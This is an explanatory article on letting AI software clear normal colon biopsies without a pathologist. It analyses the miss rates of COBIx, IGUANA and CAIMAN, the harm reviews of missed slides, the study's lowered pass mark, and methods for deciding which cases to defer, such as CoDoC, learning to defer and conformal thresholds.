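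But the study's main outcomes measure how the software's labels compare with pathologists' diagnoses, not what happens when all the delegation rules operate together. According to the protocol, the team will also use clinical details and endoscopy findings to reduce false negatives and develop the safest reporting pathway. Because the study will help design the endoscopy check, a fair test of the finished rule would need patients whose records were not used to develop it.

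The commercial ties also matter more for the example than for the general idea. Yan Jia of the University of York, who declares no competing interest, conceived the proposal. The three authors with links to Histofy (Evans, Graham and Snead) contributed the COBIx example. Histofy owns the algorithm, according to the University of Warwick. Snead also leads the validation study, and Histofy may help produce the software's predictions for it.

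The study has some safeguards. Public money funds it, and a university clinical trials unit calculates the software's performance. When the software and the pathologist disagree, at least three pathologists decide the correct category. Still, people with a stake in the product helped decide which conditions are enough to ensure safety, so a hospital would want someone else to check the list.

### Tiers for tasks

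Like the HAIF framework, the rubric in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) divides work by task instead of by case. The rubric, called automation scope of practice, is for software that generates text, such as a chatbot that drafts notes or suggests diagnoses. A hospital splits its work into tasks and gives each one a tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task relies on a doctor's judgement.

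Tier 0 tasks stay with the physician, and AI may only supply information or options. Tier 1 covers simple assistance, such as drafting a note. Tier 2 covers analysis that a clinician must review before acting on it, such as a list of possible diagnoses. In tier 3, the software may act within fixed rules, for example by scheduling routine follow-up, while the hospital keeps an audit trail and checks the results afterwards.

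Final diagnosis is a tier 0 task. Reporting a bowel biopsy as normal is a final diagnosis, so all four invented patients would go to a pathologist, including the man with a score of 0.99 and a normal endoscopy. Pan and colleagues make a task's tier stricter in some circumstances, such as when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or the consequences of an error would be hard to reverse. But they describe no circumstances in which an easy case could leave tier 0.

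Unlike the COBIx workflow, the rubric calls for extra review when a patient falls outside the population on which researchers validated the AI, or when a local audit finds that the AI performs worse for some group. Jia and colleagues treat fairness between groups as a matter for long-term evaluation, not as a reason to change how an individual case is reviewed. The validation study aims to recruit 30% of its cases from minority ethnic groups and will analyse results by sex, ethnicity and age, so it could supply evidence for a rule like the rubric's. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual, that it has no prospective evidence, and that its extra checks could slow care.

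As with HAIF, a hospital could treat clearly normal biopsies as a separate task. Here it could arguably place that task in tier 3, since Pan and colleagues call their tier assignments examples for local adaptation. However, a pathologist can verify cancer by looking at the area the software has marked, but has to search the whole slide to verify that it is normal, which is the work the software was supposed to save. A normal result can therefore be the easiest for software to get right and among the hardest for a person to verify. Jia and colleagues treat the ease for software as a reason to delegate, while under the rubric the difficulty of verification is a reason not to.

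## How often the colon biopsy tool misses disease, and what follows

The argument for letting software close normal biopsies on its own depends on the software rarely mistaking disease for healthy tissue. Much of the published evidence for large bowel biopsies concerns IGUANA (Interpretable Gland-Graphs using a Neural Aggregator), a program from the same Coventry and Warwick group as COBIx. COBIx is related to IGUANA but not identical. According to University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust, it combines a network that recognises individual cells with a second program that learns from slides labelled only with a diagnosis. IGUANA's error rate is therefore only a guide to what COBIx might achieve.

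### How IGUANA reads a slide

Graham, Minhas and colleagues (2023), in *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning*, designed IGUANA to analyse the glands, the tube-shaped pits that fill the lining of the bowel. Healthy glands are evenly spaced and look much alike, while diseased ones may branch, swell, lose their shape or disappear. The program first outlines every gland on the slide, along with its hollow centre and the cell nuclei in and around it. It then calculates 25 features for each gland, including its size and shape, how neatly the nuclei line its edge, and how many inflammatory cells lie nearby. Pathologists helped choose the features, which match what they look for themselves.

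Next, the program turns the slide into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. Each node is a gland with its 25 features, and the lines record how the glands are arranged. From the whole graph, a neural network calculates one score for how likely the slide is to be abnormal. The program can also colour the glands that raised the score and list the features responsible. On a slide with cancer, for example, it picked out large, misshapen glands with disordered nuclei.

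Graham and colleagues also gave the 25 features to a simpler method that ignores how the glands are arranged, and it did almost as well on the Coventry slides. So most of IGUANA's accuracy seems to come from the features, and a disease that changes none of them is hard for it to detect. Collagenous colitis, for instance, thickens a band of collagen just under the surface of the bowel. IGUANA outlines the surface but calculates nothing from it, and it missed 46% of slides with this disease. It missed 29% of slides with lymphocytic colitis, the other main form of microscopic colitis. The paper calls these "false positive rates", evidently by mistake, since the passage is about missed disease. IGUANA also had no feature for signet ring cells, which occur in a rare type of bowel cancer.

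### Accuracy at four laboratories

The team trained and tested IGUANA on 5,054 slides from 2,080 Coventry patients, always testing it on patients not used in its training. They then ran it on 1,537 slides from two other English hospital trusts and a laboratory in Portugal. When comparing a random abnormal slide with a random normal one, IGUANA scored the abnormal slide higher about 98% of the time at Coventry and 97% elsewhere.

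A rule-out program depends on the few abnormal slides with the lowest scores. To catch nearly all abnormal slides, the laboratory has to set a threshold so low that many healthy slides also score above it and go to a pathologist. On the Coventry slides, specificity was about 0.79 at a sensitivity of 0.97, 0.67 at 0.98, and 0.54 at 0.99. The averages for the three outside laboratories at the same sensitivities were similar, at 0.75, 0.67 and 0.55.

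Graham and colleagues consider a sensitivity of 0.99 a reasonable target. They scored IGUANA against pathologists' diagnoses, which are themselves imperfect, and UK guidelines for breast screening biopsies set the same figure. At that sensitivity, a laboratory could remove 32% of all slides from the pathologists' queue at Coventry, 31% in South Warwickshire, 17% in East Suffolk and North Essex, and 13% in Portugal.

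Much of that variation comes from the mix of slides. Bilal, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies*, tested another program on almost the same slides. In their breakdown, only about 20% of the Portuguese slides were normal, so even perfect software could have removed no more than a fifth. But the mix does not explain the result in East Suffolk and North Essex, where about 39% of the slides were normal. IGUANA removed 17% of all slides there, or only about two in five of the normal ones. That set had only 148 slides, roughly 90 of them abnormal, so the threshold for 99% sensitivity depended on the scores of one or two slides.

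A more general reason for caution about these figures is that reporting specificity at exactly 0.99 sensitivity requires knowing which of a laboratory's slides are abnormal, then choosing the threshold that catches 99% of them. A hospital that installs the software must set the threshold before it knows which of its slides are abnormal. If its slides are stained differently or come from a different scanner, the same threshold might catch 97% of the disease, or 99.5%, and the hospital would need a local study to find out.

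### What the rates mean for 1,000 slides

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 slides, 42% of them abnormal, as in the Coventry set. At a sensitivity of 0.99, IGUANA misses 1% of the 420 abnormal slides, or about 4. At a specificity of 0.54, it correctly labels 54% of the 580 normal slides as normal, or about 313. It therefore labels about 317 slides normal in total, and the NPV is 313 ÷ 317, or about 98.7%, which means roughly one "normal" label in 76 is wrong.

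The COBIx study protocol gives a different mix for routine work. Pathologists at seven UK sites reported an average of 34.5% of large bowel biopsies as normal in 2019, which leaves 65.5% abnormal. In 1,000 slides with that mix, the same software would miss about 7 of the 655 abnormal slides and clear about 186 of the 345 normal ones. The NPV would fall to about 96.6%, meaning that about one in 29 slides labelled normal would be abnormal. The following table repeats the calculation for the two less cautious thresholds.

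| Sensitivity | Specificity | 42% abnormal: missed / cleared | NPV | 65.5% abnormal: missed / cleared | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 4 / 313 | 98.7% | 7 / 186 | 96.6% |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 8 / 389 | 97.9% | 13 / 231 | 94.6% |
| 0.97 | 0.79 | 13 / 458 | 97.3% | 20 / 273 | 93.3% |

The NPV is an average over every slide the software closes, so it makes a looser threshold look safer than it is. When 42% of slides are abnormal, moving from 0.99 to 0.98 closes about 80 more slides, and about 4 of them are abnormal. That error rate of about 5% is four times the rate among the slides already closed. A hospital deciding whether to loosen the threshold should look at the error rate among the extra slides rather than the average.

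The 42% and 65.5% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of slides and the second is probably a share of requests. A request with four slides is abnormal if any one of them is. At Coventry, which appears in both sets of figures, 58% of the study slides were normal, but only 34.4% of biopsies in 2019 were. The difference in counting may explain much of that gap. The NPV for slides can therefore be higher than the NPV for the patients who would receive the reports.

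### Reviewing 220 missed slides

Evans and colleagues tried to find out how many missed abnormalities would harm the patient. They re-examined the slides that IGUANA had wrongly labelled normal among the 5,054 from Coventry. After they removed ten that were outside its scope or turned out to be normal, 220 slides remained, from 164 patients (7.9% of all patients in the set).

The 220 missed slides are 10.4% of the abnormal ones, so IGUANA's sensitivity in this review was just under 0.90. At a sensitivity of 0.99, it would have missed about 21. There were only 116 false positives, which implies a specificity of about 0.96. If 42% of slides are abnormal, IGUANA would miss about 44 of every 1,000 slides at this threshold, and one in 14 of its "normal" labels would be wrong. The error review therefore used a very different threshold from the one for 99% sensitivity.

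When pathologists re-examined 218 of the missed slides, half showed some form of inflammation and 60 showed a polyp or a possible polyp. Another ten were normal or had only trivial changes. The disease often occupied a very small part of the slide. In one case, IGUANA detected a small area of dysplasia, but the rest of the slide was healthy and the overall score was normal. In another, the diseased fragment was so small that the program left it out of the graph. Three slides had spirochaetosis, the infection that Jia and colleagues had used as a hypothetical weakness of COBIx. The pathologists judged image quality to be poor on only six slides, so it explained few of the errors.

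A clinical team then read the patients' records and estimated what would have happened if IGUANA's answer had been the final report. They used a scale designed by the Royal College of Pathologists for reviewing pathologists' mistakes. For 129 patients, IGUANA had analysed every large bowel sample from the colonoscopy, so the team could judge the case as a whole.

| Harm | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
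| None | No effect on care | 114 (88.4%) |
| Minimal | A delay of less than 3 months, or unnecessary non-invasive tests | 10 (7.8%) |
| Minor | A delay of more than 3 months, or unnecessary invasive tests | 3 (2.3%) |
| Moderate | Moderate illness caused by delay or by unnecessary tests or treatment | 1 (0.8%) |
| Major | Severe illness, loss of an organ or its function, or death | 1 (0.8%) |

The patient with major harm had an adenocarcinoma (the usual type of bowel cancer) made up mainly of signet ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. Graham and colleagues had already listed signet ring cells among the features that IGUANA did not detect but could be extended to detect. Of the 15 patients who would have come to some harm, six had inflammation and five had microscopic colitis. For 11 of the 15, the harm was delayed treatment.

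The most common reason an error did no harm was that another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease (40 instances). The next most common was that the abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed and that needed no further action (39). In 18 instances the abnormality was too minor to change anything, and in 10 the patient was already receiving the right care. The other reasons, such as symptoms that went away without treatment, were rarer.

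### How much the harm scores can show

Evans and colleagues conclude that IGUANA may be more suitable for use than its 7.9% error rate suggests. They are right that a missed harmless polyp and a missed cancer should not count equally. But the 88.4% figure is easy to misread because it covers all patients with at least one missed slide, including some who would never have received an automatic report. If the software flags any slide, a pathologist reads all the slides in that case. That probably applies to most of the 40 instances in which another biopsy showed the disease. Excluding those 40 leaves 15 harmful errors among roughly 89 patients, or about one in six. The exact share is uncertain because some patients had more than one reason for avoiding harm, and others may also have had a flagged slide.

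The team also scored each missed slide as though it were the patient's only one, and found that 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm, nearly all of it minimal or minor. This figure is inflated for patients with several samples, as Evans and colleagues say, but it may be closer to the truth for patients with only one, because no other biopsy could reveal the disease.

One can't simply add the protection from the endoscopy check either. The check should catch most of the missed polyps, but the team had scored most of those as harmless. It should catch few cases of microscopic colitis, which account for a third of the harmful errors. The check would reduce the total number of misses, but a larger share of the remaining misses would probably be harmful.

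The scoring required some guesswork. To call a delay "minimal", the team had to assume that someone would find the disease within three months, but a patient with a normal report may not have another biopsy for years, if ever. The records also came from patients whose doctors had received the correct diagnosis, whereas a false normal report might have led a doctor to stop a treatment that the team counted as protection. Nobody could have known on the day of the report that a patient's symptoms would later go away.

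Two pathologists examined each missed slide independently and settled disagreements together, but they knew the original diagnosis. That knowledge matters more when deciding whether faint inflammation is significant than when confirming a cancer. The methods section describes no similar double scoring for harm. Two of the authors, Graham and Snead, co-founded Histofy, although the authors' affiliations also include two hospital surgery departments. Commercial ties could make a judgement such as "no further action needed" too optimistic, though they do not mean the scores are wrong. A more convincing review would use outside clinicians who did not know whether a person or a program had made each error, and would include errors by pathologists for comparison.

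The review provides fairly good evidence that most of IGUANA's errors at this threshold were minor and that at least one was serious. It doesn't establish how often serious errors happen, because one major harm among 2,080 patients is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 370. A stricter threshold would prevent most of the 220 misses, but perhaps not the worst one, a signet ring cancer. IGUANA may have given that cancer a very low score because none of the features it uses described signet ring cells.

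### The misses that remain at 99% sensitivity

Bilal and colleagues did examine errors at the stricter setting, with a program called CAIMAN (Colorectal AI Model for Abnormality Detection). CAIMAN extends an earlier version of the same diagnosis-only learning method that COBIx uses. It cuts the slide into small square tiles instead of outlining glands, and learns from the diagnosis of the whole slide, without anyone marking where the disease is. For each tile, it estimates the probability of normal tissue, a growth or another abnormality. It then weights these probabilities by its confidence and averages them over all tiles to get the slide's scores.

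At a sensitivity of 0.99, CAIMAN's specificity was about 0.56 at Coventry and in Portugal, 0.45 in South Warwickshire and 0.26 in East Suffolk and North Essex. IGUANA also performed poorly at that last site, so the slides there may be difficult for software in general. At Coventry, CAIMAN could clear 84% of normal slides at the same sensitivity if it only had to separate growths from normal tissue, but only 48% for inflammation and other non-neoplastic disease. Non-neoplastic disease therefore limits the savings, even when a program detects cancer well.

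CAIMAN missed 22 of 2,294 abnormal Coventry slides at this threshold. Three pathologists reviewed the 22 and decided that 16 were normal, which would leave only six real errors. One of the 22 slides contained cancerous cells. CAIMAN had detected the abnormal area, but the area covered only two tiles, and averaging over the whole slide hid it. IGUANA missed an area of dysplasia for a similar reason. The software that Mayall and colleagues used in Taunton avoids this problem by giving each case its most serious tile label, but then one wrongly labelled tile is enough for a healthy case to be labelled abnormal.

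The reduction from 22 errors to six is partly due to how the review worked. The pathologists re-examined only the slides on which the software and the original diagnosis disagreed. If both had missed the same disease, the slide was not re-examined and still counts as a correct "normal". The review could therefore remove errors from the software's record but could hardly add any. One of the three reviewers was Snead, a co-founder of Histofy. The team had also excluded badly blurred slides and some with slight abnormalities, including some cases of spirochaetosis, so the software might make more errors in routine work.

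In 2023 Graham and colleagues knew of no tool in clinical use that screened out normal large bowel biopsies. *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence* (Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prescreening tool, POLARIS, which is also meant to assist pathologists. The study used 15,079 slides from 2,993 patients, three times as many slides as the Coventry set.

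### The COBIx study and its pass mark

Under its October 2025 protocol, the COBIx validation study is to include about 10,000 cases, most of them from hospital archives and about 1,100 of them new cases that the sites enrol in sequence. One of the ten sites, Wolverhampton, withdrew after contributing 65 cases. The study seeks out rare diseases, including signet ring cell cancer, so it should show how the software handles the kind of case that IGUANA missed. The team fixes the threshold in advance from other data, which avoids the weakness of choosing it after seeing the answers.

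Under the protocol, COBIx will count as "a good tool" if its sensitivity is at least 0.95 and its NPV is at least 0.90. At an NPV of 0.90, one in ten automatic normal labels could be wrong. With the average UK mix of normal and abnormal samples, a sensitivity of 0.95 would miss about 33 abnormal samples per 1,000 tested, compared with about 7 at the 0.99 that Graham and colleagues had called reasonable. Snead, who leads the COBIx study, was a senior author on the Graham paper.

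The first version of the protocol, *COBIx Protocol* (2023), set the pass mark at above 0.98 for both sensitivity and NPV. The second version, dated March 2024, lowered it to 0.95 for sensitivity and 0.90 for NPV, and the change log includes no reason. Recruitment had begun the previous December, but the interim analysis was still far off, so disappointing interim results cannot explain the change.

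Arithmetic may partly explain the lower targets. With 65.5% of samples abnormal, a program with a sensitivity of 0.98 misses about 13 abnormal samples per 1,000. Even if it cleared all 345 normal samples, its NPV would be 345 ÷ 358, or 96.4%. Reaching the original NPV target of 0.98 would take a sensitivity of about 0.99 and no false positives, which is close to impossible on a typical UK caseload. At a sensitivity of 0.95, the highest possible NPV is about 91%, so the new target of 0.90 is demanding for a program that only just meets the sensitivity target. The real concession is the lower sensitivity target, which the arithmetic does not require.

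If COBIx passes the study, a hospital would not have to accept one wrong report in ten. COBIx may do much better than the minimum, the hospital could choose a stricter threshold, and the endoscopy and history checks should remove some errors. Still, a pass alone would not show that the AI-only pathway is safe enough. The measured sensitivity and NPV, and the diseases COBIx misses, will matter more.

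The protocol also allows the team to retrain the software partway through. If the interim analysis of the first 40% of archived cases shows a sensitivity below 0.94 or an NPV below 0.88, the team will retrain COBIx on those cases. They will then test the new version only on cases outside the interim analysis, recruited from September 2024 onwards. This keeps the training and test cases separate but leaves fewer cases for the final test. As with CAIMAN, experts review only cases on which the software and a pathologist disagree, so they cannot find disease that both missed.

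An earlier entry in the study register listed September 2025 as the planned publication date. The later protocol scheduled the clinical results for the end of June 2026, and University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust had posted none when it updated the entry on 17 June. The results will mainly be counted by sample, whereas a normal report covers all of a patient's samples. A patient with inflammation in all three samples gets a false normal report only if COBIx misses all three, but a patient with one small cancer and two healthy samples gets a false normal report if COBIx misses the cancer and correctly clears the other two.

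## Learning from data which cases to hand over

The developers of the colon biopsy tools set their thresholds by aiming for a sensitivity that seemed reasonable, such as 0.99. A hospital can instead calculate a threshold if it is willing to put a number on the harm of a missed disease and the value of a clinician's time. With records of past cases, it can also estimate which cases its clinicians judge more reliably than the software does.

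### A threshold from costs

An early rule of this kind comes from Chow, who studied in 1970 how many errors a recognition program avoids by declining to answer some cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates the rule. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty *c*, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and the program should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for handing over a case is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the program answers only when its confidence is at least 95%.

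Chow's rule treats all errors alike, but a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. A version for rule-out needs three quantities: the cost of a missed disease (*L*), the cost of a clinician's review (*r*), and the share of abnormal cases that the clinician catches (*s*). If a case has probability *p* of being abnormal, the expected costs are:

- closing the case: *pL*
- sending it to a clinician: *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

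The second cost includes the disease that the clinician also misses. Closing the case is cheaper when *pL* is less than *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, which simplifies to

*p* < *r* / (*sL*)

Suppose a missed disease counts as much as 1,000 reviews and the clinician catches 95% of abnormal cases. A clinician should then review any sample whose chance of being abnormal is above 1 in 950, or about 0.1%. If calibrated software scores a sample as normal at 0.99, the sample has a 1% chance of being abnormal. This is nearly ten times the threshold, so the software should not close the case without review.

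The formula can also be used to work out, from a known error rate, how much avoiding a miss must be worth to justify review. In the earlier calculation for IGUANA at 99% sensitivity, about one in 76 of its "normal" labels was wrong. Closing all those slides without review would be better than reviewing them all only if avoiding one miss were worth less than the work of about 80 reviews.

Someone still has to choose *L*, and doubling it halves the threshold. But the choice is explicit, so doctors and patients can debate it. The formula also leaves out some downsides, such as the false alarms a reviewer may raise.

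The threshold also depends on *s*. If clinicians caught only half of the abnormal cases, the threshold would roughly double to 0.2%, because each review would prevent less harm. *s* also probably varies with the kind of case.

### When the clinician is also fallible

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" for methods that account for the human's errors. In training, the method adds the software's errors on the cases it keeps to the human's errors on the cases it hands over, and looks for the split with the lowest total. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected error is the same for every case.

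Their example is a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If it decides which cases to hand over only by its own uncertainty, it will send these to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at detecting them and the patient would be better off with the program's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all errors are equally serious and review carries no penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case if the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the software. Suppose the software's confidence is 90% on one slide, of a kind that pathologists get right 85% of the time, and 97% on another, of a kind that they get right 99% of the time. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.05 would hand over the first slide and keep the second. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would do the opposite. Their framework can also include a penalty for each review, which may differ from case to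 case.

To train such a system, developers add "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. Training always rewards the correct diagnosis, and it also rewards deferral on past cases that the clinician got right. Suppose clinicians are excellent with one group of patients and poor with another. A simple program trained to diagnose everyone may do badly with both groups, but one trained with the option to defer can leave the first group to the clinicians and specialise in the second.

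The early evidence was mostly artificial. Madras and colleagues used data they call semi-synthetic, and Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with simulated experts. Many hospitals could not use the method because it requires retraining the diagnostic software, which regulators often make manufacturers keep fixed.

### How CoDoC divides the cases

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) leaves the diagnostic software unchanged and adds a small program that decides when to use its answer. A team mostly from Google described it in a preprint, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in July 2023. The method has four steps:

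1. For each of a set of past cases, the team collects the software's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and the truth as established by a biopsy or another test. It needs no images.
2. The team chooses the score above which the software's answer counts as "disease", and a weight that sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity.
3. CoDoC estimates how much better or worse the clinicians do than the software at each score. The preprint calls this the advantage function.
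4. In new cases, CoDoC defers wherever the clinicians have the advantage. Typically the software decides at very low and very high scores, and clinicians decide in between.

Suppose that among past cases with scores near 0.4, clinicians were right 90% of the time and the software 65%. CoDoC would hand new cases with such scores to a clinician. If both were right about 99% of the time on cases with scores near 0.02, but the software slightly more often, CoDoC would accept the software's answer for those cases.

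The third step is difficult because few past cases have any particular score, and fewer still have both that score and the disease. An earlier scheme for referring mammograms searches directly for the thresholds that work best on past cases. With little data, many thresholds may work equally well. CoDoC instead lets each case also count towards nearby scores, which gives a smooth curve with definite crossing points. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two approaches gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but smoothing did better on a small US dataset.

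### Mammograms and tuberculosis

The largest breast screening test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram, sometimes with a third opinion. CoDoC either used the software's answer or deferred to the result of that whole process.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
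| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the setting that reduced false positives, the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint's abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

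The announcement, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), goes too far in saying that CoDoC achieved this "without missing any true positives". CoDoC found about 283 of the 414 cancers and double reading found about 280, so the total did not fall, but CoDoC may have missed some cancers that the readers had found.

On the smaller US dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%. The test half of that dataset had about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means one was missed. That sample is too small to show how often CoDoC would miss cancer in routine use.

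For tuberculosis, the team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-rays are used to decide who should have a sputum test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three of five commercial programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with a person reading the X-rays of one in every three or four people. It did not significantly improve the other two programs, which were the strongest of the five.

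To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted these ranges to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still gained almost nothing with the two strongest programs. Radiologists presumably read correctly some of the cases those programs got wrong, but the scores did not show which ones. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

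All these results come from simulations using old records that already included the clinicians' decisions. Nobody tested whether clinicians would read a mammogram the same way if they received only the cases the software handed over.

### Misses that are not equally serious

Jia and colleagues object that confidence alone ignores how critical a decision is. This objection applies only partly to CoDoC, which weights a missed disease differently from a false alarm but gives all missed diseases the same weight. In a bowel biopsy, a missed harmless polyp would count as much as a missed cancer.

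A version weighted by harm could give each disease its own *L*. Each disease's probability would be multiplied by the share of its cases that the clinician catches and by the harm of missing it. The sum over all diseases is the harm that a review is expected to prevent, and software should close the case only if this sum is less than the cost of the review.

Suppose missing a harmless polyp counts as much as 10 reviews, and missing a cancer counts as much as 5,000 reviews. One sample has a 3% chance of being a harmless polyp, and another has a 0.1% chance of being a cancer. With *s* = 0.95, reviewing the first sample would prevent harm equal to about 0.3 reviews, so the software can close it. Reviewing the second would prevent harm equal to nearly 5 reviews, so a pathologist should read it, even though it is 30 times less likely to be abnormal.

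This would answer much of the objection about rule-out. It would not settle whether software should ever diagnose cancer by itself, as CoDoC can at high scores, because that also depends on the harm of a false diagnosis. This approach also requires a believable probability for each disease. COBIx has not learned to detect graft versus host disease and so cannot provide a probability for it, which means a hospital would still need the rule that sends transplant patients' samples to a pathologist.

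### Tests with real readers

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on the 324 chest X-rays from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The AI alone was correct on 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI on 92.3%. A standard system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%. When the system could also send a finding to a radiologist along with the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the AI still decided about 62% of the findings alone.

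The improvement is large, but it may not save much time. The best version did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture" or "enlarged heart". A rule with no other input treats every X-ray the same way, so if it sends even one finding to a radiologist, that radiologist has to open every X-ray. Sun and colleagues in effect learned which tasks to give to whom, rather than which patients. They also pooled the radiologists' answers into one combined reader, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work with any single radiologist. They got similar results on two larger datasets, but simulated both the AI's answers and the assisted readings.

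*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether clinicians behave as usual when they know that the AI has deferred. The researchers asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

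| On conditions where the AI's prediction was usually wrong | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

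In the cost formula, *s* fell from 0.69 to 0.58 because of a message on the screen. Simulations such as CoDoC's hold *s* constant. The effect may be smaller when software hands over a whole case, because these clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison. Even so, a hospital should measure how well its clinicians read deferred cases rather than rely on their earlier record.

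### When the scores stop being reliable

The cost formula uses the real probability of disease, so it works only if the software's scores are calibrated. To check calibration, a hospital can group past cases by score and compare each group's score with the share that turned out to be abnormal. If cases scored at a 5% risk are abnormal 10% of the time, the hospital can correct the scores. For rule-out, the correction has to be accurate at the bottom of the scale, where risks of 0.1% and 1% look almost the same on a chart but lead to opposite decisions. The choice of method for estimating confidence may also matter most at that end. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI on brain scans, cites a comparison of nine such methods for answers to questions about medical images, and their results differed most where confidence was high.

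Software that is well calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another. *Answer or Defer?* points out that decisions based on predicted probabilities shift when the balance of normal and abnormal cases changes. Suppose software calibrated at a hospital where 10% of cases are abnormal gives a case a 0.1% risk of disease. At a hospital where 40% are abnormal, the odds of disease are six times as high, so a case that looks the same has a risk of about 0.6%. A threshold that was safe at the first hospital would be too lenient at the second, even if the software recognised disease equally well at both.

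Unfamiliar images cause a different problem, because the software may be confident but wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested software on camera images of the digestive tract. When the test images were a random sample from the same collection as the training images, the most confident quarter of the answers were all correct. When the image resolution differed, 85.2% of the most confident quarter were correct. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the software missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal cases there.

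The study's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that deferral "reliably triages confident-normal cases". Together, the figures imply that about 36% of the images in the confident quarter were abnormal, and that nearly one in five of the confident "normal" answers was wrong. Accuracy had improved mainly because the software recognised healthy images well.

Some methods try to detect unfamiliar images directly. One uses an ensemble of separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning sign. But networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Many developers don't report uncertainty at all. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), reviews have found that evaluations of medical language models rarely report it, although reporting standards now include it.

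### Bounding the miss rate without calibrated scores

Conformal methods can limit the error rate even when the scores are badly calibrated, because they use the scores only to rank cases. To use one for rule-out, a laboratory could collect 999 past abnormal cases that the developers did not use in training and sort them by the software's abnormality score. It would then set the threshold at the tenth lowest score and close only new cases that score below it.

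The 999 scores divide the scale into 1,000 intervals, ten of which lie below the threshold. If the next abnormal case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall into each interval, so the chance of missing the case is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, assuming no tied scores. This guarantee holds even if the software is poor, but then many healthy cases will score above the threshold, and the laboratory will close fewer of them.

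The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones. A new scanner, a different stain or a change in which patients have biopsies could break it without any visible sign. Like calibration, the guarantee is an average, so the software could miss every case of a rare cancer and stay within the 1% limit. The limit is on the share of abnormal cases that the software misses, not the share of closed cases that are abnormal. In IGUANA's calculated results, missing 1% of abnormal slides still left between 1.3% and 3.4% of the closed slides abnormal, depending on the caseload.

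### How many cases a test needs

A hospital can estimate the error rate among closed cases by having pathologists read a sample of them. Suppose they read *n* cases and find no missed disease. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

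| Closed cases read, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the rate is below the 0.1% threshold from the cost formula, a hospital would therefore need about 3,000 closed cases without a miss. If pathologists found one miss, the hospital would need about 4,700. Dvijotham and Cemgil say CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred cases for training. That may be enough to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is usually more accurate at each score, but it is far too few to show that misses are this rare.

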